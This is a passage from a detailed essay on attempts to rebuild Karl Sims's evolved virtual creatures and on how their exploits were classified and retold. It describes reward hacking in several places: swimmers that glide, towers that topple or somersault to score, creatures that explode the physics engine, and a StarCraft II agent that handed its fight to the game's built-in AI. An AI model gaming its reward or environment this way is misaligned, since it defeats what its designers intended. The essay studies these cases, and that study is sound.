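MathEngine handled contacts in the same way, by requiring that touching surfaces not move into each other, whereas Sims had used impulses and temporary springs. Taylor and Massey note that Sims's approach to joints was fast, but that a constraint solver can potentially cope better with many simultaneous contacts and with bodies whose parts form closed loops.

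The drawback is that the joints can drift apart. Suppose a small weight is held 1 metre from a pivot, so it should move in a circle. If the program moves it in a straight line during each time step, it ends up too far from the pivot. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the gap is 5 millimetres at 2 metres per second and 12 centimetres at 10 metres per second.

MathEngine closed such gaps with Baumgarte stabilisation, which adds a corrective pull that grows with the error. ODE, another physics engine, lets the programmer set the strength of a similar correction. At a setting of 0, the bodies eventually drift apart. At 1, the engine tries to remove the whole error in the next step. ODE's user guide advises against using 1 because approximations in the engine prevent a complete repair, and it recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8.

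The correction can add energy that no effector supplied. At ODE's default setting of 0.2, closing a fifth of the 12-centimetre gap in one step requires a speed of about 0.5 metres per second. Taylor and Massey don't give the setting they used.

### Swimmers that pushed once and coasted

The simplest fitness measure was the distance a creature's centre of mass moved during the test. In water, this tended to select creatures that thrust once, then coasted and soon stopped.

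Taylor and Massey thought longer tests might have helped in some cases. The table compares an invented glider with a paddler that swims at a steady 0.3 metres per second. The glider starts at 2 metres per second. Drag proportional to the square of its speed initially slows it by 2 metres per second every second, so it travels 2 ln(1 + *t*) metres in *t* seconds.

| Length of test | Glider | Paddler | Speed at which paddling matches the glider |
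|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 4.8 m | 3.0 m | 0.48 m/s |
| 30 s | 6.9 m | 9.0 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 50 s | 7.9 m | 15.0 m | 0.16 m/s |

A longer test lets slower paddlers win, but a beginner that paddles at 0.1 metres per second would lose to this glider even after 50 seconds. A 50-second test also takes about five times as much computing as a 10-second one. Taylor and Massey could never be sure that a creature would keep moving after the test ended, however long it was.

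They also tried Sims's rule of giving more weight to movement late in the test. This helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often when one-push swimmers took over in the early generations. The rule can only favour creatures that are still moving by then, and few random creatures are. In the example, the glider is still coasting at 0.18 metres per second after ten seconds, faster than the beginner moves by paddling.

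A glider can improve only if its single push evolves into a repeated stroke, but a mutation that spoils the push without supplying a working stroke lowers the score. Taylor and Massey concluded that in many cases the population had reached a local optimum, with no easy mutations leading to anything better.

To choose a parent, their program drew two creatures and picked the fitter one 90% of the time, however large the difference between them. This should have protected slow beginners better than Sims's method, which gave creatures offspring in proportion to their fitness, so a glider with a huge lead had many more. But the program still chose a glider over a weaker swimmer nine times out of ten.

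Measuring movement at several moments raised another problem. If the program rewarded movement in any direction at each moment, creatures gained no advantage by swimming straight. If it rewarded only one direction, the experimenters had to choose it, and a creature that swam well at 60 degrees to it would get half the credit. Taylor and Massey found such choices easy enough to make, but each one made the measure more complicated.

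### Bodies that unfolded

Some creatures folded themselves up at the start of the test and then unfolded in one direction. This raised their score by moving their centre of mass, even though they did not keep travelling.

A chain of five cylinders, each 1 metre long, can fold in a zigzag until all five lie side by side. Its centre of mass is then half a metre from one end of the stack. If that end stays in place while the chain straightens, the centre of mass moves 2 metres, to a point 2.5 metres from that end. With ten cylinders it would move 4.5 metres. These figures are upper limits, since the back end of a real chain would slip, especially in water. Taylor and Massey don't say how far their creatures unfolded, or whether they were in water or on land.

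The unfolding trick resembles toppling, because in both cases a body scores by changing its shape or posture once. But Sims's relaxation step would not prevent it, because a folded creature can lie flat and stable until its effectors switch on. Weighting late movement more heavily in the score might not help either, since a creature could unfold slowly and still be moving at the end.

As an alternative, Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by the distance its least-moving part travelled. The chain in the example would then score zero because one end never moves, and so would a tower that fell over with its foot in place. The rule doesn't penalize swimmers that push once and glide, because every part of their bodies travels. Taylor and Massey don't report how well the rule worked.

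They thought a careful enough fitness measure could presumably rule out every undesired behaviour, but a long list of exceptions would defeat their purpose, which was to generate creatures from a simple, high-level description of a task. Simple measures did sometimes produce the behaviour they wanted.

Another option was to slow the spread of the cheats without changing the fitness measure. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and exchange only a few members, so gliders can take over one population while another is still evolving the ability to paddle. Taylor and Massey ran some initial experiments with this kind of incomplete mixing, but not enough to tell whether it worked.

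### Bodies that exploded

Some creatures evolved movements with forces and speeds too great for MathEngine to handle at the time step Taylor and Massey usually used, 0.05 seconds. The solver then failed to find a consistent set of joint forces, so the engine calculated wrong velocities and the body parts flew off in random directions.

The target-angle effectors could have contributed to creatures exploding if the program calculated their torque once per step. Strong damping could then overshoot and make a small limb spin faster and faster, as drag could do to a thin plate under the Euler method. Taylor and Massey tried to limit the joint forces, which should have stopped this acceleration early, but creatures still exploded.

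An explosion could also earn a very high score. If a creature had five equal parts and one flew 100 metres while the others stayed where they were, its centre of mass would move 20 metres, more than twice as far as the glider in the example travelled in 50 seconds. Taylor and Massey don't say whether any exploding creature scored well before they added safeguards.

Taylor and Massey's first safeguard relied on warnings that the engine gave when a simulation was close to breaking down. Their program counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test if they passed a threshold. It also checked throughout the test for signs of an actual explosion, such as very high velocities, and stopped any exploded creature at once. These checks suit sudden breakdowns but might miss a swimmer that gained a little energy at every step, although Taylor and Massey report no case like Sims's twitching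 swimmers.

Shorter time steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower. The program saved time by removing hopeless creatures early. It discarded any creature whose controller had no connection to its effectors, and stopped any that had not moved after a third of the test. Halfway through, it stopped those that had moved less than a fifth as far as the weakest survivor of the previous generation had in a whole test. A creature swimming at a steady speed was therefore stopped at that point only if it would have finished with less than two fifths of that survivor's distance.

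Their runs were probably fast largely because many tests stopped early. With 240 new creatures in each generation, 50 generations of full ten-second tests would add up to 33 hours of simulated time, but a run took at most eight hours. Taylor and Massey describe the simulation as only "somewhat faster than real time", which suggests that most tests ended early.

Other engines had similar weaknesses. In a review for Game Developer (2000), Jeff Lander and Chris Hecker put three of them through twelve tests designed to break them, and scored each result from 0 to 1. MathEngine held joints together well, scoring 0.9 when a 5-kilogram cube had to hold up a 5,000-kilogram cube, although it added a little energy. It scored 0.2 for stacking boxes, because the boxes bounced and gained energy, and the program crashed with more than 10 or 12 of them. Havok, a rival engine, gained energy and exploded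 in the hanging-cube test when the reviewers stiffened its joints and pushed the large cube.

Lander and Hecker tested a later version of MathEngine than the one Taylor and Massey had used for the creatures. Taylor and Massey found the later version much more stable, but still expected an evolutionary system on any engine to need checks like theirs. Lander and Hecker made their tests so harsh because users and artists tend to create arrangements that break simulators. An evolving population does this far more persistently, with thousands of new bodies in every run.

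### The behaviours that returned

Many of the evolved swimmers were snake-like. Others pushed against the water with appendages, including two that Taylor and Massey named "Breast Stroke" and "Two Legged Kicker". Some spiralled forward like a corkscrew, a movement that Sims doesn't describe among his own swimmers.

Taylor and Massey had less time for experiments on land, but some crawlers evolved. One, called "Archer", used its whole body to move, and another, "Spider", pushed itself along with its appendages. Taylor and Massey don't mention toppling or say whether they let creatures settle before the test, so their crawlers are little help in judging how readily Sims's towers would evolve again.

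The published creatures are also weak evidence of how often runs succeeded, because Taylor and Massey often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures seemed interesting or unusual. This would have ended many dull runs early.

Miconi and Channon judged by eye that Taylor and Massey's results "do not compare favourably" with Sims's or with those of their own later rebuild, described in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*. They admitted that this judgement was partly subjective and suggested comparing the speed of a creature's limbs with the speed of its whole body. If the limbs move much faster than the creature advances, it is wasting effort. Taylor and Massey published pictures and films but no speeds, so readers can't use their paper to make this comparison.

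Their paper reports no jumping, light-following or competition for a cube. In *Artificial Life Techniques for Generating Controllers for Physically Modelled Characters*, Taylor wrote at the time that he knew of no later work, by Sims or anyone else, in which competing creatures evolved both their bodies and their controllers. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), he still counted Sims's contests among the most impressive results in virtual evolution.

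### Thomas Ray's exploding creatures

Thomas Ray, the biologist who had commented on Sims's contest in 1996, built another version on the same engine, which Taylor helped him learn to use. Ray relied mostly on users' choices instead of a fitness measure. A user picked an appealing creature, looked at mutated copies of it and chose one as the next parent. Ray hoped that people would breed virtual pets this way and grow attached to them.

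Ray wrote one automatic fitness measure, which brought a form of Sims's following task to MathEngine. It rewarded creatures for following an object that jumped to random positions, and he added about a dozen of the resulting followers to his collection. He planned the task as the first stage of evolving creatures to "love", by moving towards one another and staying in contact.

Ray tolerated much larger errors in the physics than Taylor and Massey did. He tried two methods of collision detection, was satisfied with neither, and usually left collisions switched off. Several boxes could then occupy the same space, and the program calculated drag on every surface, including those hidden inside other boxes. Ten boxes in one place met ten times the drag of a single box, so a limb built this way could push as hard as a much larger one. Ray noticed that such creatures reached unnatural speeds, but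 he still liked the movements the system produced.

Ray first evolved creatures from a body with six flat panels in a row and six bars along each side. A random search had produced this body, which was attractive but hardly moved, so he selected its descendants for motion. The parts moved more over a few generations, and then one descendant exploded. Ray reasoned that an explosion was also motion, and more of it than any other creature in the series had produced. An automatic measure of movement might have picked the same creature, but Ray chose it knowing that it had exploded.

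He bred from it and selected for longer survival. The explosions came later and later, and eventually stopped. In the final creature, Ladder13, the panels shake and slide through one another, and all the parts scatter and whirl. More shaking then pulls them back into place, and the cycle can repeat.

Ray says only that the shaking "somehow" restores the body. The engine probably restores it largely by correcting joint errors, which pulls separated parts back towards their joints. With collisions switched off, the parts can pass through each other as they move back.

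Taylor and Massey write that Ray selected creatures whose parts would fly apart but "always eventually" return to their proper positions, and rejected those that could not recover. Ladder13 fits that description, but Ray also kept creatures that do not. Ladder13's ancestor explodes, and Magnets02 and LittleArmShakey hover between exploding and pulling back together until they finally explode.

In *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets Video*, Ray lists these creatures under the heading "Exploding, or Not". Ladder13 appears twice, first for about a second with the note "fast explode", and later for a longer sequence. Ray advises users to restart Magnets02 and LittleArmShakey if they explode too quickly, because they usually last a long time.

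## Later rebuilds: which behaviours and which cheats came back

In *Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (2007), Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague described a complete rebuild of Sims's system on the ODE physics engine. He later bred creatures to jump, using two fitness measures in turn. Each had a loophole that let creatures score without jumping.

### Towers and somersaults

Krčah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached during the test. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced real jumpers about 15 centimetres tall, which rose about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced towers that never moved but scored well because their centre of gravity was high from the start.

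Such a tower doesn't have to be very tall. If the jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it starts at 7.5 centimetres and peaks at 14.5. A uniform tower 29 centimetres tall also has its centre of gravity at 14.5 centimetres. The tower could fall over afterwards, because only the greatest height its centre of gravity reaches counts.

Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much as the jumpers. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. As it somersaulted, its foot swung high into the air, and the program counted the height of the foot as a jump.

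Sims had measured the height of a creature's lowest part. If the program identifies the lowest part at each moment, the part it measures changes from the foot to the head as the creature turns over. The table shows all three measures for the real jumper and for some invented bodies 70 centimetres tall, roughly the height needed for a tenfold score.

| Behaviour | Centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Lowest part at each moment |
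|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Uniform tower stands still | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole turns over, always touching the ground | 70 cm | 70 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole turns over in the air | 70 cm | 70 cm | 52 cm |

In the last row, a fast kick spins the pole through half a turn in the 0.38 seconds its head takes to reach the ground. Halfway through, the pole is horizontal but the head has fallen only a quarter of the way, so the whole creature is about 52 centimetres off the ground. If the pole spins half as fast, it lands flat, and its lowest part never rises more than about 4 centimetres. A slow somersault would therefore have scored little or nothing on Sims's measure, but a fast one could still have beaten a real jump.

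If creatures were scored on how far their centre of gravity rose above its starting height, the tower and both poles would score zero. But a creature could then score by starting folded up and then standing.

### Walking on other engines

Walking was the easiest of Sims's tasks to reproduce. Krčah's rebuild kept all the body and control features of the original creatures and produced a variety of walkers. Other researchers changed much more of the system and still got creatures that moved well over land.

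Miconi and Channon replaced Sims's 23 neuron functions with two standard ones. Each neuron added up its weighted inputs and passed the total through an S-shaped curve. No neuron could oscillate on its own, so any rhythm had to come from several connected parts. They also banned cycles from the genotype graph, so one node could no longer grow into a chain of segments.

Fourteen of their 15 runs still produced creatures that moved by repeated strokes, although one of these improved only late and clearly performed poorly at the end. Some crawled on a symmetrical pair of limbs and others wound along like snakes. "Bouncers" oscillated their joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward. In most runs, scores stayed low until an oscillating mechanism first appeared, then rose quickly and levelled off. By then the population had usually settled on one type of body, and selection mainly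 refined it.

Miconi and Channon ignored the first eighth of each test to penalise creatures that fell down and scored through "sheer length", but they don't say whether any had done so. Their tests lasted 100 simulated seconds, so a tower had 12.5 seconds to fall before scoring began. Unlike Sims's relaxation step, this left the muscles switched on, so a creature could gain by delaying its fall, though the gain would be small in such a long test. A 10-metre tower that fell late would average only about 0.06 metres per second over the 87.5 seconds that counted, compared with 0.5 in Sims's test.

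One of their settings may have favoured long bodies. They set the mass of a limb to 0.8 × tanh(volume), which levels off at 0.8 as limbs get larger. A limb with a volume of 1 has a mass of 0.61, and one with a volume of 8 has a mass of 0.80, only 31% more. A real limb of the same material would be eight times as heavy. Long limbs are still harder to swing, but a creature could grow tall without becoming much heavier.

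Chaumont, Egli and Adami describe a rebuild that could switch between several ready-made physics engines in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*. They ran their experiments on ODE and kept Sims's blocks and directed graphs, but gave each joint only one degree of freedom to make the simulation more stable. Many of the ways Sims's creatures moved evolved again, including gaits like those of caterpillars, snakes and lizards. Some creatures walked on two or four legs. Others rolled or pushed themselves along awkwardly, and Chaumont and colleagues thought better gaits would eventually replace these movements.

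Chaumont and colleagues also varied the size of the population while keeping the total number of tests constant. Creatures improved fastest with 300 individuals over 100 generations, the numbers Sims had used. The team reports no exploits, but there may have been some, since the walkers are only background to their paper and they had little reason to describe failed runs.

By 2013, researchers treated walking as a routine check that a system worked. Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, call forward movement a common baseline result. Their creatures ran on Nvidia's PhysX engine and moved by muscles instead of motors in the joints. Each muscle was a spring between two points on neighbouring body parts, and the controller changed the spring's stiffness.

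A follow-up, *Trading control intelligence for physical intelligence*, reports that evolution could move nearly all the control needed for walking or jumping from the brain to the arrangement of the muscles. Jumping came back in at least two rebuilds.

### Swimming without a fluid simulator

Chaumont and colleagues evolved no swimmers because their physics engine, ODE, doesn't simulate fluids. Krčah evolved swimmers with the same engine, so this obstacle could be overcome. Sims had simulated only drag, not a full fluid, and a programmer can add drag to an engine that handles only solid bodies.

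Adding drag by hand could bring back the error that makes thin plates speed up under the Euler method. A reliable physics engine doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the added code.

### Following a target

Creatures that moved towards a target were much harder to evolve than walkers. In *Evolution of sustained foraging in three-dimensional environments with physics*, Chaumont and Adami (2016) replaced Sims's light with food placed 10 metres from the creature. Sensors on the root block gave the food's direction and distance. Walking evolved reliably within 20 generations, but after 40 generations only 3% of 400 runs had produced a creature that took at least two different paths when the food was in different places.

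Early in a run, the scores depended mostly on luck, because a creature that always moves the same way reaches the food only when the food is in its path. Chaumont and Adami estimated that they would need 20 to 30 food positions per creature to test the skill fairly, which would make a single experiment take several weeks. Instead, they used four well-chosen positions and gradually made them more random as the creatures improved.

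They took the geometric mean of the scores from different positions, which penalises a creature that succeeds in only one direction. Suppose one creature scores 1.0 for food straight ahead and 0.1 for each of three other positions, while another scores 0.3 for each of the four. The first has the higher ordinary average, 0.325 to 0.3, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.3 to about 0.18.

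Chaumont and Adami inspected the best creature from each run by eye, chose one, and started hundreds of new runs from copies of it. After five rounds of this, their best creatures reached several food sources in a row more than 90% of the time. Sims had also started some runs with creatures from earlier ones, but he doesn't say whether his light-followers evolved this way.

Lessin and colleagues evolved their creatures in steps, first to move forward, then to turn left and right, then to turn towards a light, and then to reach it. Further steps included striking the light and retreating from it. After each step, the program locked the circuit for the new skill so that later mutations couldn't damage it, and added a single control that switched the skill on or off. By their count, Sims's best light-following creatures had perhaps four distinguishable behaviours, and theirs had about twice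 as many.

This method needs a fitness measure for every step. If a creature cheated on an early test, the program would lock in the cheat and build later skills on top of it. Lessin's summary for Robohub, *Evolved virtual creatures as content* (2015), explains that the original system also saved computing time by ruling out certain body changes after the first skill. A later version retested old skills, so the body could keep adapting to new ones.

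Krčah also evolved light-followers. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), reports that local circuits in each body part were enough for steering, without the central group of neurons that Sims's creatures had.

### Fighting and throwing

Miconi and Channon rebuilt Sims's contest for the cube. Miconi then replaced the cube with combat in *In Silicon No One Can Hear You Scream* (2008), in which creatures damaged each other by hitting. When two limbs collide, the program has to determine which creature did the damage. Miconi divided the damage according to how much each limb had contributed to the collision and its depth.

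Miconi reports a wide range of bodies and fighting styles. Lessin and colleagues argued that the combat was essentially target-following, since a creature that kept moving towards its opponent would collide with it and score damage. On that view, Miconi's fighters needed no skills beyond those of Sims's light-followers.

The scoring also depended on how the simulator handled contact, because the depth of a collision depends on the time step as well as the force of the blow. If the simulator let fast limbs sink in too far, a creature could score more damage than it should. Miconi's account of the scoring doesn't show whether this happened.

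Chaumont and colleagues evolved creatures to throw a block as far as possible. They attached the block to the end of an arm and added a small circuit that always released it eventually, although the rest of the controller could release it earlier. Some creatures swung another body part like a baseball bat to hit the block, and others drop-kicked it. When the block's shape could also evolve, it tended to become a flat square.

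One thrower, the "acrobat", began by standing on the block. It jerked itself into a somersault and let go when the block was at its highest point. A somersaulting tower was a cheat in Sims's walking test because it couldn't move around, but the task here was only to throw, so using the fall to send the block further was legitimate.

The measure had a possible loophole. It used the distance between the block and the centre of gravity of the thrower's body, so a creature could raise its score by moving away from its own throw. If the block landed 10 metres ahead and the thrower fell back a metre, the score would be 11. Chaumont and colleagues don't report any creature that did this.

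The table shows where each of Sims's tasks came back, including the earlier work on MathEngine.

| Sims's task | Rebuilds in which it evolved again | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Taylor and Massey, Krčah | Taylor and Massey used a different drag rule |
| Walking | Taylor and Massey, Krčah, Miconi and Channon, Chaumont and colleagues, Lessin and colleagues | Different joints, neurons or muscles |
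| Jumping | Krčah, *Trading control intelligence for physical intelligence* | Krčah used different fitness measures |
| Following | Ray, Krčah, Lessin and colleagues, Chaumont and Adami | Chaumont and Adami used food instead of a light |
| Contest for the cube | Miconi and Channon | Standard neurons and a different way of choosing opponents |

### The cheats that returned

Creatures in later rebuilds again exploited loopholes in the fitness measure in several ways. Krčah's towers and poles, like Sims's toppling walkers, scored well because they were tall. Taylor and Massey's swimmers pushed once and then coasted. A better physics engine can't prevent these cheats, because they work even when gravity and momentum are simulated correctly.

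Simulator faults also caused trouble again in later rebuilds. Neither Taylor and Massey nor Lehman and colleagues report a rebuild in which swimmers gained energy by twitching or jumpers launched themselves by knocking corners together. Those exploits depended on errors in Sims's own code, while later creatures exploited or triggered errors in their own simulators. The bodies of Taylor and Massey's creatures exploded, and Cheney's soft robots gained energy by sinking into the ground between time steps.

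Lehman and colleagues describe a similar error in NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots whose controllers evolve during play. Players could build walls to teach the robots to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in Torque, a widely used game engine.

Miconi and Channon's settings probably left less room for this sort of exploit. They used time steps of 0.01 seconds and limited each joint to 4 radians per second, so a limb took at least 39 steps to make a quarter turn. The names of their settings suggest that the physics engine was ODE. They had it correct separated joints gently, removing only 1.5% of the error per step. For a 1-centimetre gap, this adds a closing speed of 1.5 centimetres per second, compared with 20 at ODE's default setting, but the gap takes nearly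 half a second to shrink by half.

It is hard to say how common exploits were, because researchers often leave them out of their reports. Krčah's 2008 conference slides, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, list jumping among four tasks. He chose a winning score for each task and counted how many tests it took to reach it. A somersaulting pole can also reach the winning score for jumping, so the score alone doesn't show whether a creature cheated. The slides don't mention the towers or the somersaults, which Lehman and colleagues described in an account that appeared ten years later.

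Newer projects, such as Anne and colleagues' 2025 wrestlers and Tiwary and colleagues' 2026 contest, build on Sims's idea without trying to reproduce his results, so they can't show how readily his creatures' behaviours would evolve again. But the rules of the 2026 contest suggest that its designers still expected robots to exploit the simulator.

### Why the rebuilds reproduced only part of Sims's work

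Sims published neither his code nor many of his settings. Miconi and Channon write that the lack of information on "crucial aspects" of his system made it harder to replicate. Settings that look minor can greatly affect whether a run succeeds. In one of Krčah's comparisons, 3% of runs that started from random two-node creatures failed to produce a creature that reached the winning score within 30,000 tests, compared with 93% of runs that started from random four-node creatures.

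But some of the missing details probably mattered little. Miconi and Channon got good walkers after replacing Sims's neurons and removing his repeated segments, and Krčah reports in his thesis that the choice of neuron functions had no significant effect on evolution. A wrong guess about the starting population would therefore do more harm to an attempt to repeat Sims's work than a wrong guess about the neuron functions.

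The simulated physics may explain more of the difference in how the creatures moved. Taylor attributes the beauty of Sims's creatures as much to the accurate physics as to their controllers. The rebuilds handled contacts and muscles differently. Sims limited each muscle's strength by the size of the blocks it joined, whereas Miconi and Channon gave every motor the same limit. Such changes could favour different gaits, though walking still evolved on MathEngine, ODE and PhysX. The changes matter more for the cheats, because an exploit like the corner launch needs one particular error in the physics.

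Limited computing power was a serious obstacle at first, but less of one after about 2005. One of Sims's runs needed at most 30,000 tests of ten seconds, or about three and a half days of simulated time. Each of Miconi and Channon's runs used 500,000 tests of 100 seconds, or about 579 simulated days. Krčah could finish a run in 70 minutes on seven computers.

Computing power still limited the harder tasks. Even with up to 144 processor cores, Chaumont and Adami couldn't test each creature on enough food positions. Taylor also points out that projects without a fixed fitness measure, in which creatures live and reproduce in a shared world, could simulate only a couple of hundred creatures at a time. He thinks these small populations probably held evolution back, although he doubts that larger ones would be enough.

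Many of the gaps in the table may exist because few people tried those experiments. Only Miconi and Channon rebuilt the cube contest, and Miconi moved on to fighting. Chaumont and colleagues chose a physics engine that didn't simulate water. We can learn little from these gaps about whether Sims's results were hard to repeat, because they don't reflect failed attempts.

Sims's results also look easier to obtain than they were because he showed only the best creatures from many evolutions. Taylor and Massey dropped runs that looked dull. Chaumont and Adami also picked their best creatures by eye, but reported how many runs they picked from. Miconi and Channon plotted all 15 of their runs, including the one that failed, and criticised earlier accounts, Sims's among them, for relying on descriptions and screenshots.

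A rare behaviour can look normal if an experimenter makes enough attempts. If 3% of runs produce a creature that follows a target, as in Chaumont and Adami's first stage, ten runs have about a 26% chance of producing at least one, and 50 runs have about a 78% chance. Fifty of Sims's three-hour runs would have taken just over six days.

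## How the exploits were interpreted and retold

Sims described the exploits in only a few sentences, so most people know them from later accounts, whose writers often used them to make their own points. Hayles used them to argue that a simulation reflects its designer's preferences. AI safety researchers now cite the falling creatures as an early case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

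### Sorting Sims's cases

Lehman and colleagues use the heading "misspecified fitness functions" for cases where the fitness function rewards something other than what the experimenters intended. In cases of "unintended debugging", evolution exploits a bug that nobody had noticed. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the behaviour would still score well in a simulator without bugs.

The table applies this test to all of Sims's cases. Lehman and colleagues classify only the toppling, the twitching and the corner launches.

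| Behaviour | Would it work without simulator errors? | Class | What Sims changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toppling in the walking test | Yes | Misspecified fitness function | How the test began |
| Circling or gliding in water | Yes | Misspecified fitness function | The score |
| Falling onto the cube | Yes | Misspecified fitness function, if it is an exploit at all | How and where creatures started |
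| Twitching in water | No | Unintended debugging | How the program calculated motion |
| Launching from a corner contact | No | Unintended debugging | Unpublished |
| Moving by hitting itself with paddles | No, if Hayles is right about the cause | Unintended debugging | Unknown |

The type of repair is a less reliable guide. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the 2018 collection and covers more kinds of machine learning. It distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, sometimes according to what the researchers fixed. In one case, AI players in the game StarCraft II ran out of the area where they controlled their armies, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked, so the paper counts this as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had penalised the players for leaving, the paper would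 have counted it as a flaw in the reward.

By that rule, toppling could be a flaw in either the environment or the reward. Sims kept his speed measure and changed the start of the test, which would make it a flaw in the environment. The programmer of *Genetic Robots* dealt with it by ignoring early movement, which would make it a flaw in the reward. Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment define the task together.

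An experimenter can also deal with a physics error by changing the test. Sims could have kept the Euler method and given zero to any swimmer that moved faster than its effectors could have propelled it, although swimmers that gained only a little energy from the error would have survived. Taylor and Massey did something similar when they stopped the test of any creature that exploded.

Asking about an error-free simulator doesn't settle every case either. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and scored them with the physicists' energy model. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists complained that this violated the laws of physics and patched their model, but the next results violated another law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list this as a misspecified fitness function,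 but it was also a fault in the physics model, because the energy model served as the fitness function. Sims's cases are easier to classify because his program simulated a creature's movement and then scored it in a separate step.

Someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Sims's simulated water never moved. He accepted this physical inaccuracy as an approximation but treated the energy that swimmers gained from the Euler method as an error.

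### Hayles on the designer's preferences

Hayles argues that a designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness measure and become explicit when he steps in to encourage some results and prevent others. She points to two of Sims's words, "interesting" and "inelegant". Sims was making his own judgement when he called the tower's strategy inelegant, because his program had no measure of elegance. A tower lying on the cube could score as well as a creature that had crawled there.

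She concludes from this that a full account of the simulation has to include the designer and the viewers as well as the program. She calls this arrangement a distributed cognitive system, meaning that people and machines share the work of thinking. The creatures can be simple because the designer adds constraints when their environment doesn't provide enough. She thinks his control is limited, since he relies on evolution to produce solutions he hasn't thought of.

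Ray's exploding creatures support her argument. Taylor and Massey treated explosions as failures, while Ray bred from a creature that exploded, so what counted as a fault depended on what the experimenter wanted.

Some of Sims's repairs followed from his stated aims rather than his taste. He set out to evolve creatures that could move over land, and a tower that has fallen flat can't go any further, so it fails regardless of anyone's opinion about elegance. He also wanted physically plausible behaviour, which gave him a reason to fix the simulator. He wrote his papers after making the repairs, so they can't prove what he intended beforehand, but Lehman and colleagues, with Sims as a co-author, report that he was hoping for limbs or snake-like motion when the towers appeared.

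This reply is weaker for the cube contest. A creature lying on the cube had done what the task required, so Hayles is right that Sims was applying his own preference.

She takes the argument too far when she cites the paddle-hitting creatures as an example of what Sims found inelegant. He used that word only for falling onto the cube. He used "interesting" to compare ways of pairing opponents, and preferring one way of pairing them is different from deciding to correct a physics error.

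A designer who repeatedly intervenes might seem to be rigging the result. Hal Finney raised this concern in 1997 on Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. After another member described a video of evolving creatures without knowing who made it, Finney replied that such simulations are sometimes "cooked" to make one outcome almost inevitable. Witham (1997), in *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, guessed that the creatures were Sims's and called his system "pretty general".

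The exploits support Witham's view, because a rigged simulation would be unlikely to produce towers that Sims didn't want. Lehman and colleagues similarly argue that such surprises show digital evolution doesn't simply reflect its creators' wishes. The repairs also left many ways of moving possible. Relaxation stopped creatures from benefiting from an initial fall, but it didn't favour inchworms over lizards.

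### Exploits as a way to find bugs

Lehman and colleagues see exploits of the simulator as useful because they expose faults that would otherwise stay hidden. In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept coming. This raised the record score for such programs from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug, even though people had been playing the game for decades. Feldt's work on braking aircraft led him to propose using evolution to test software, which researchers later recognised as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

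Sims called letting the evolving creatures find bugs in the physics simulation a lazy and often amusing approach to debugging, but "not necessarily the most practical". He didn't explain why, but one reason is that an exploit shows that a bug exists without showing where it is.

Selection also favours only the errors that raise a creature's score. If a fault made feet slip too easily, creatures would probably evolve some other way to move, and the experimenter might never notice. Moriarty and Miikkulainen found a fault of this kind only because evolution was taking five times as long as before. The main motor of their simulated robot arm wasn't working, and the arm was reaching its targets by whipping its elbow around to turn the whole robot.

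A direct test is faster when the programmer knows what to look for. To check for an energy leak, Sims could have let a single undamped limb swing on a spring and seen whether its energy grew. That would take seconds, while an evolutionary run took about three hours. Evolution is more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, such as one triggered by an unusual contact between two corners.

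Lehman and colleagues advise experimenters to watch their simulated creatures regularly, which is how Krčah caught his somersaulting poles.

### How the story reached AI safety

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, started an online thread to collect examples of AI systems behaving badly. One commenter quoted Sims's remark about creatures "simply falling over" and recalled a story that the winners in the first version of the software grew very tall and fell towards the target. Another comment quoted Hayles's passage about the paddles and the cube.

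The recollection was partly right. Tall creatures did score well by falling in Sims's first walking tests, but those tests had no target. The commenter had probably confused them with the cube contest or the light-following task. Hayles describes tall creatures only in the contest, where the cube was a target, so a reader could easily have taken her account as confirmation of the whole story.

Hayles, too, merges separate tasks. Her essay opens with creatures crawling, hopping and jumping "always toward the light" until their creator gives them the cube as a new goal. Sims used the light only to evolve creatures that followed it, and he evolved the creatures that competed for the cube in a separate version of his system. Hayles also writes that he used a formula to set the starting positions and limited the creatures' height. In his paper, Sims describes the sloping plane instead of a formula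 and mentions no maximum height.

Other retellings suggest that the creatures had intentions. Lehman and colleagues' caption for the toppling walker describes creatures that "fall strategically", although a rigid tower falls because it is unbalanced. Sims calls the behaviours in his outtakes "cheating". Cheating implies knowing the rules, but none of the creatures' sensors measured their fitness. Hayles writes that the creatures were "yearning for the light", but she presents this as her own reaction to the video and asks why viewers respond that way.

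Part of her answer is that people use stories to make sense of unexpected behaviour. She cites a study by Joan Lucariello in which young children made up the most stories about surprising actions, such as a girl pouring water over her birthday candles. This may also be why people retell the story about the towers more often than the one about the inchworms.

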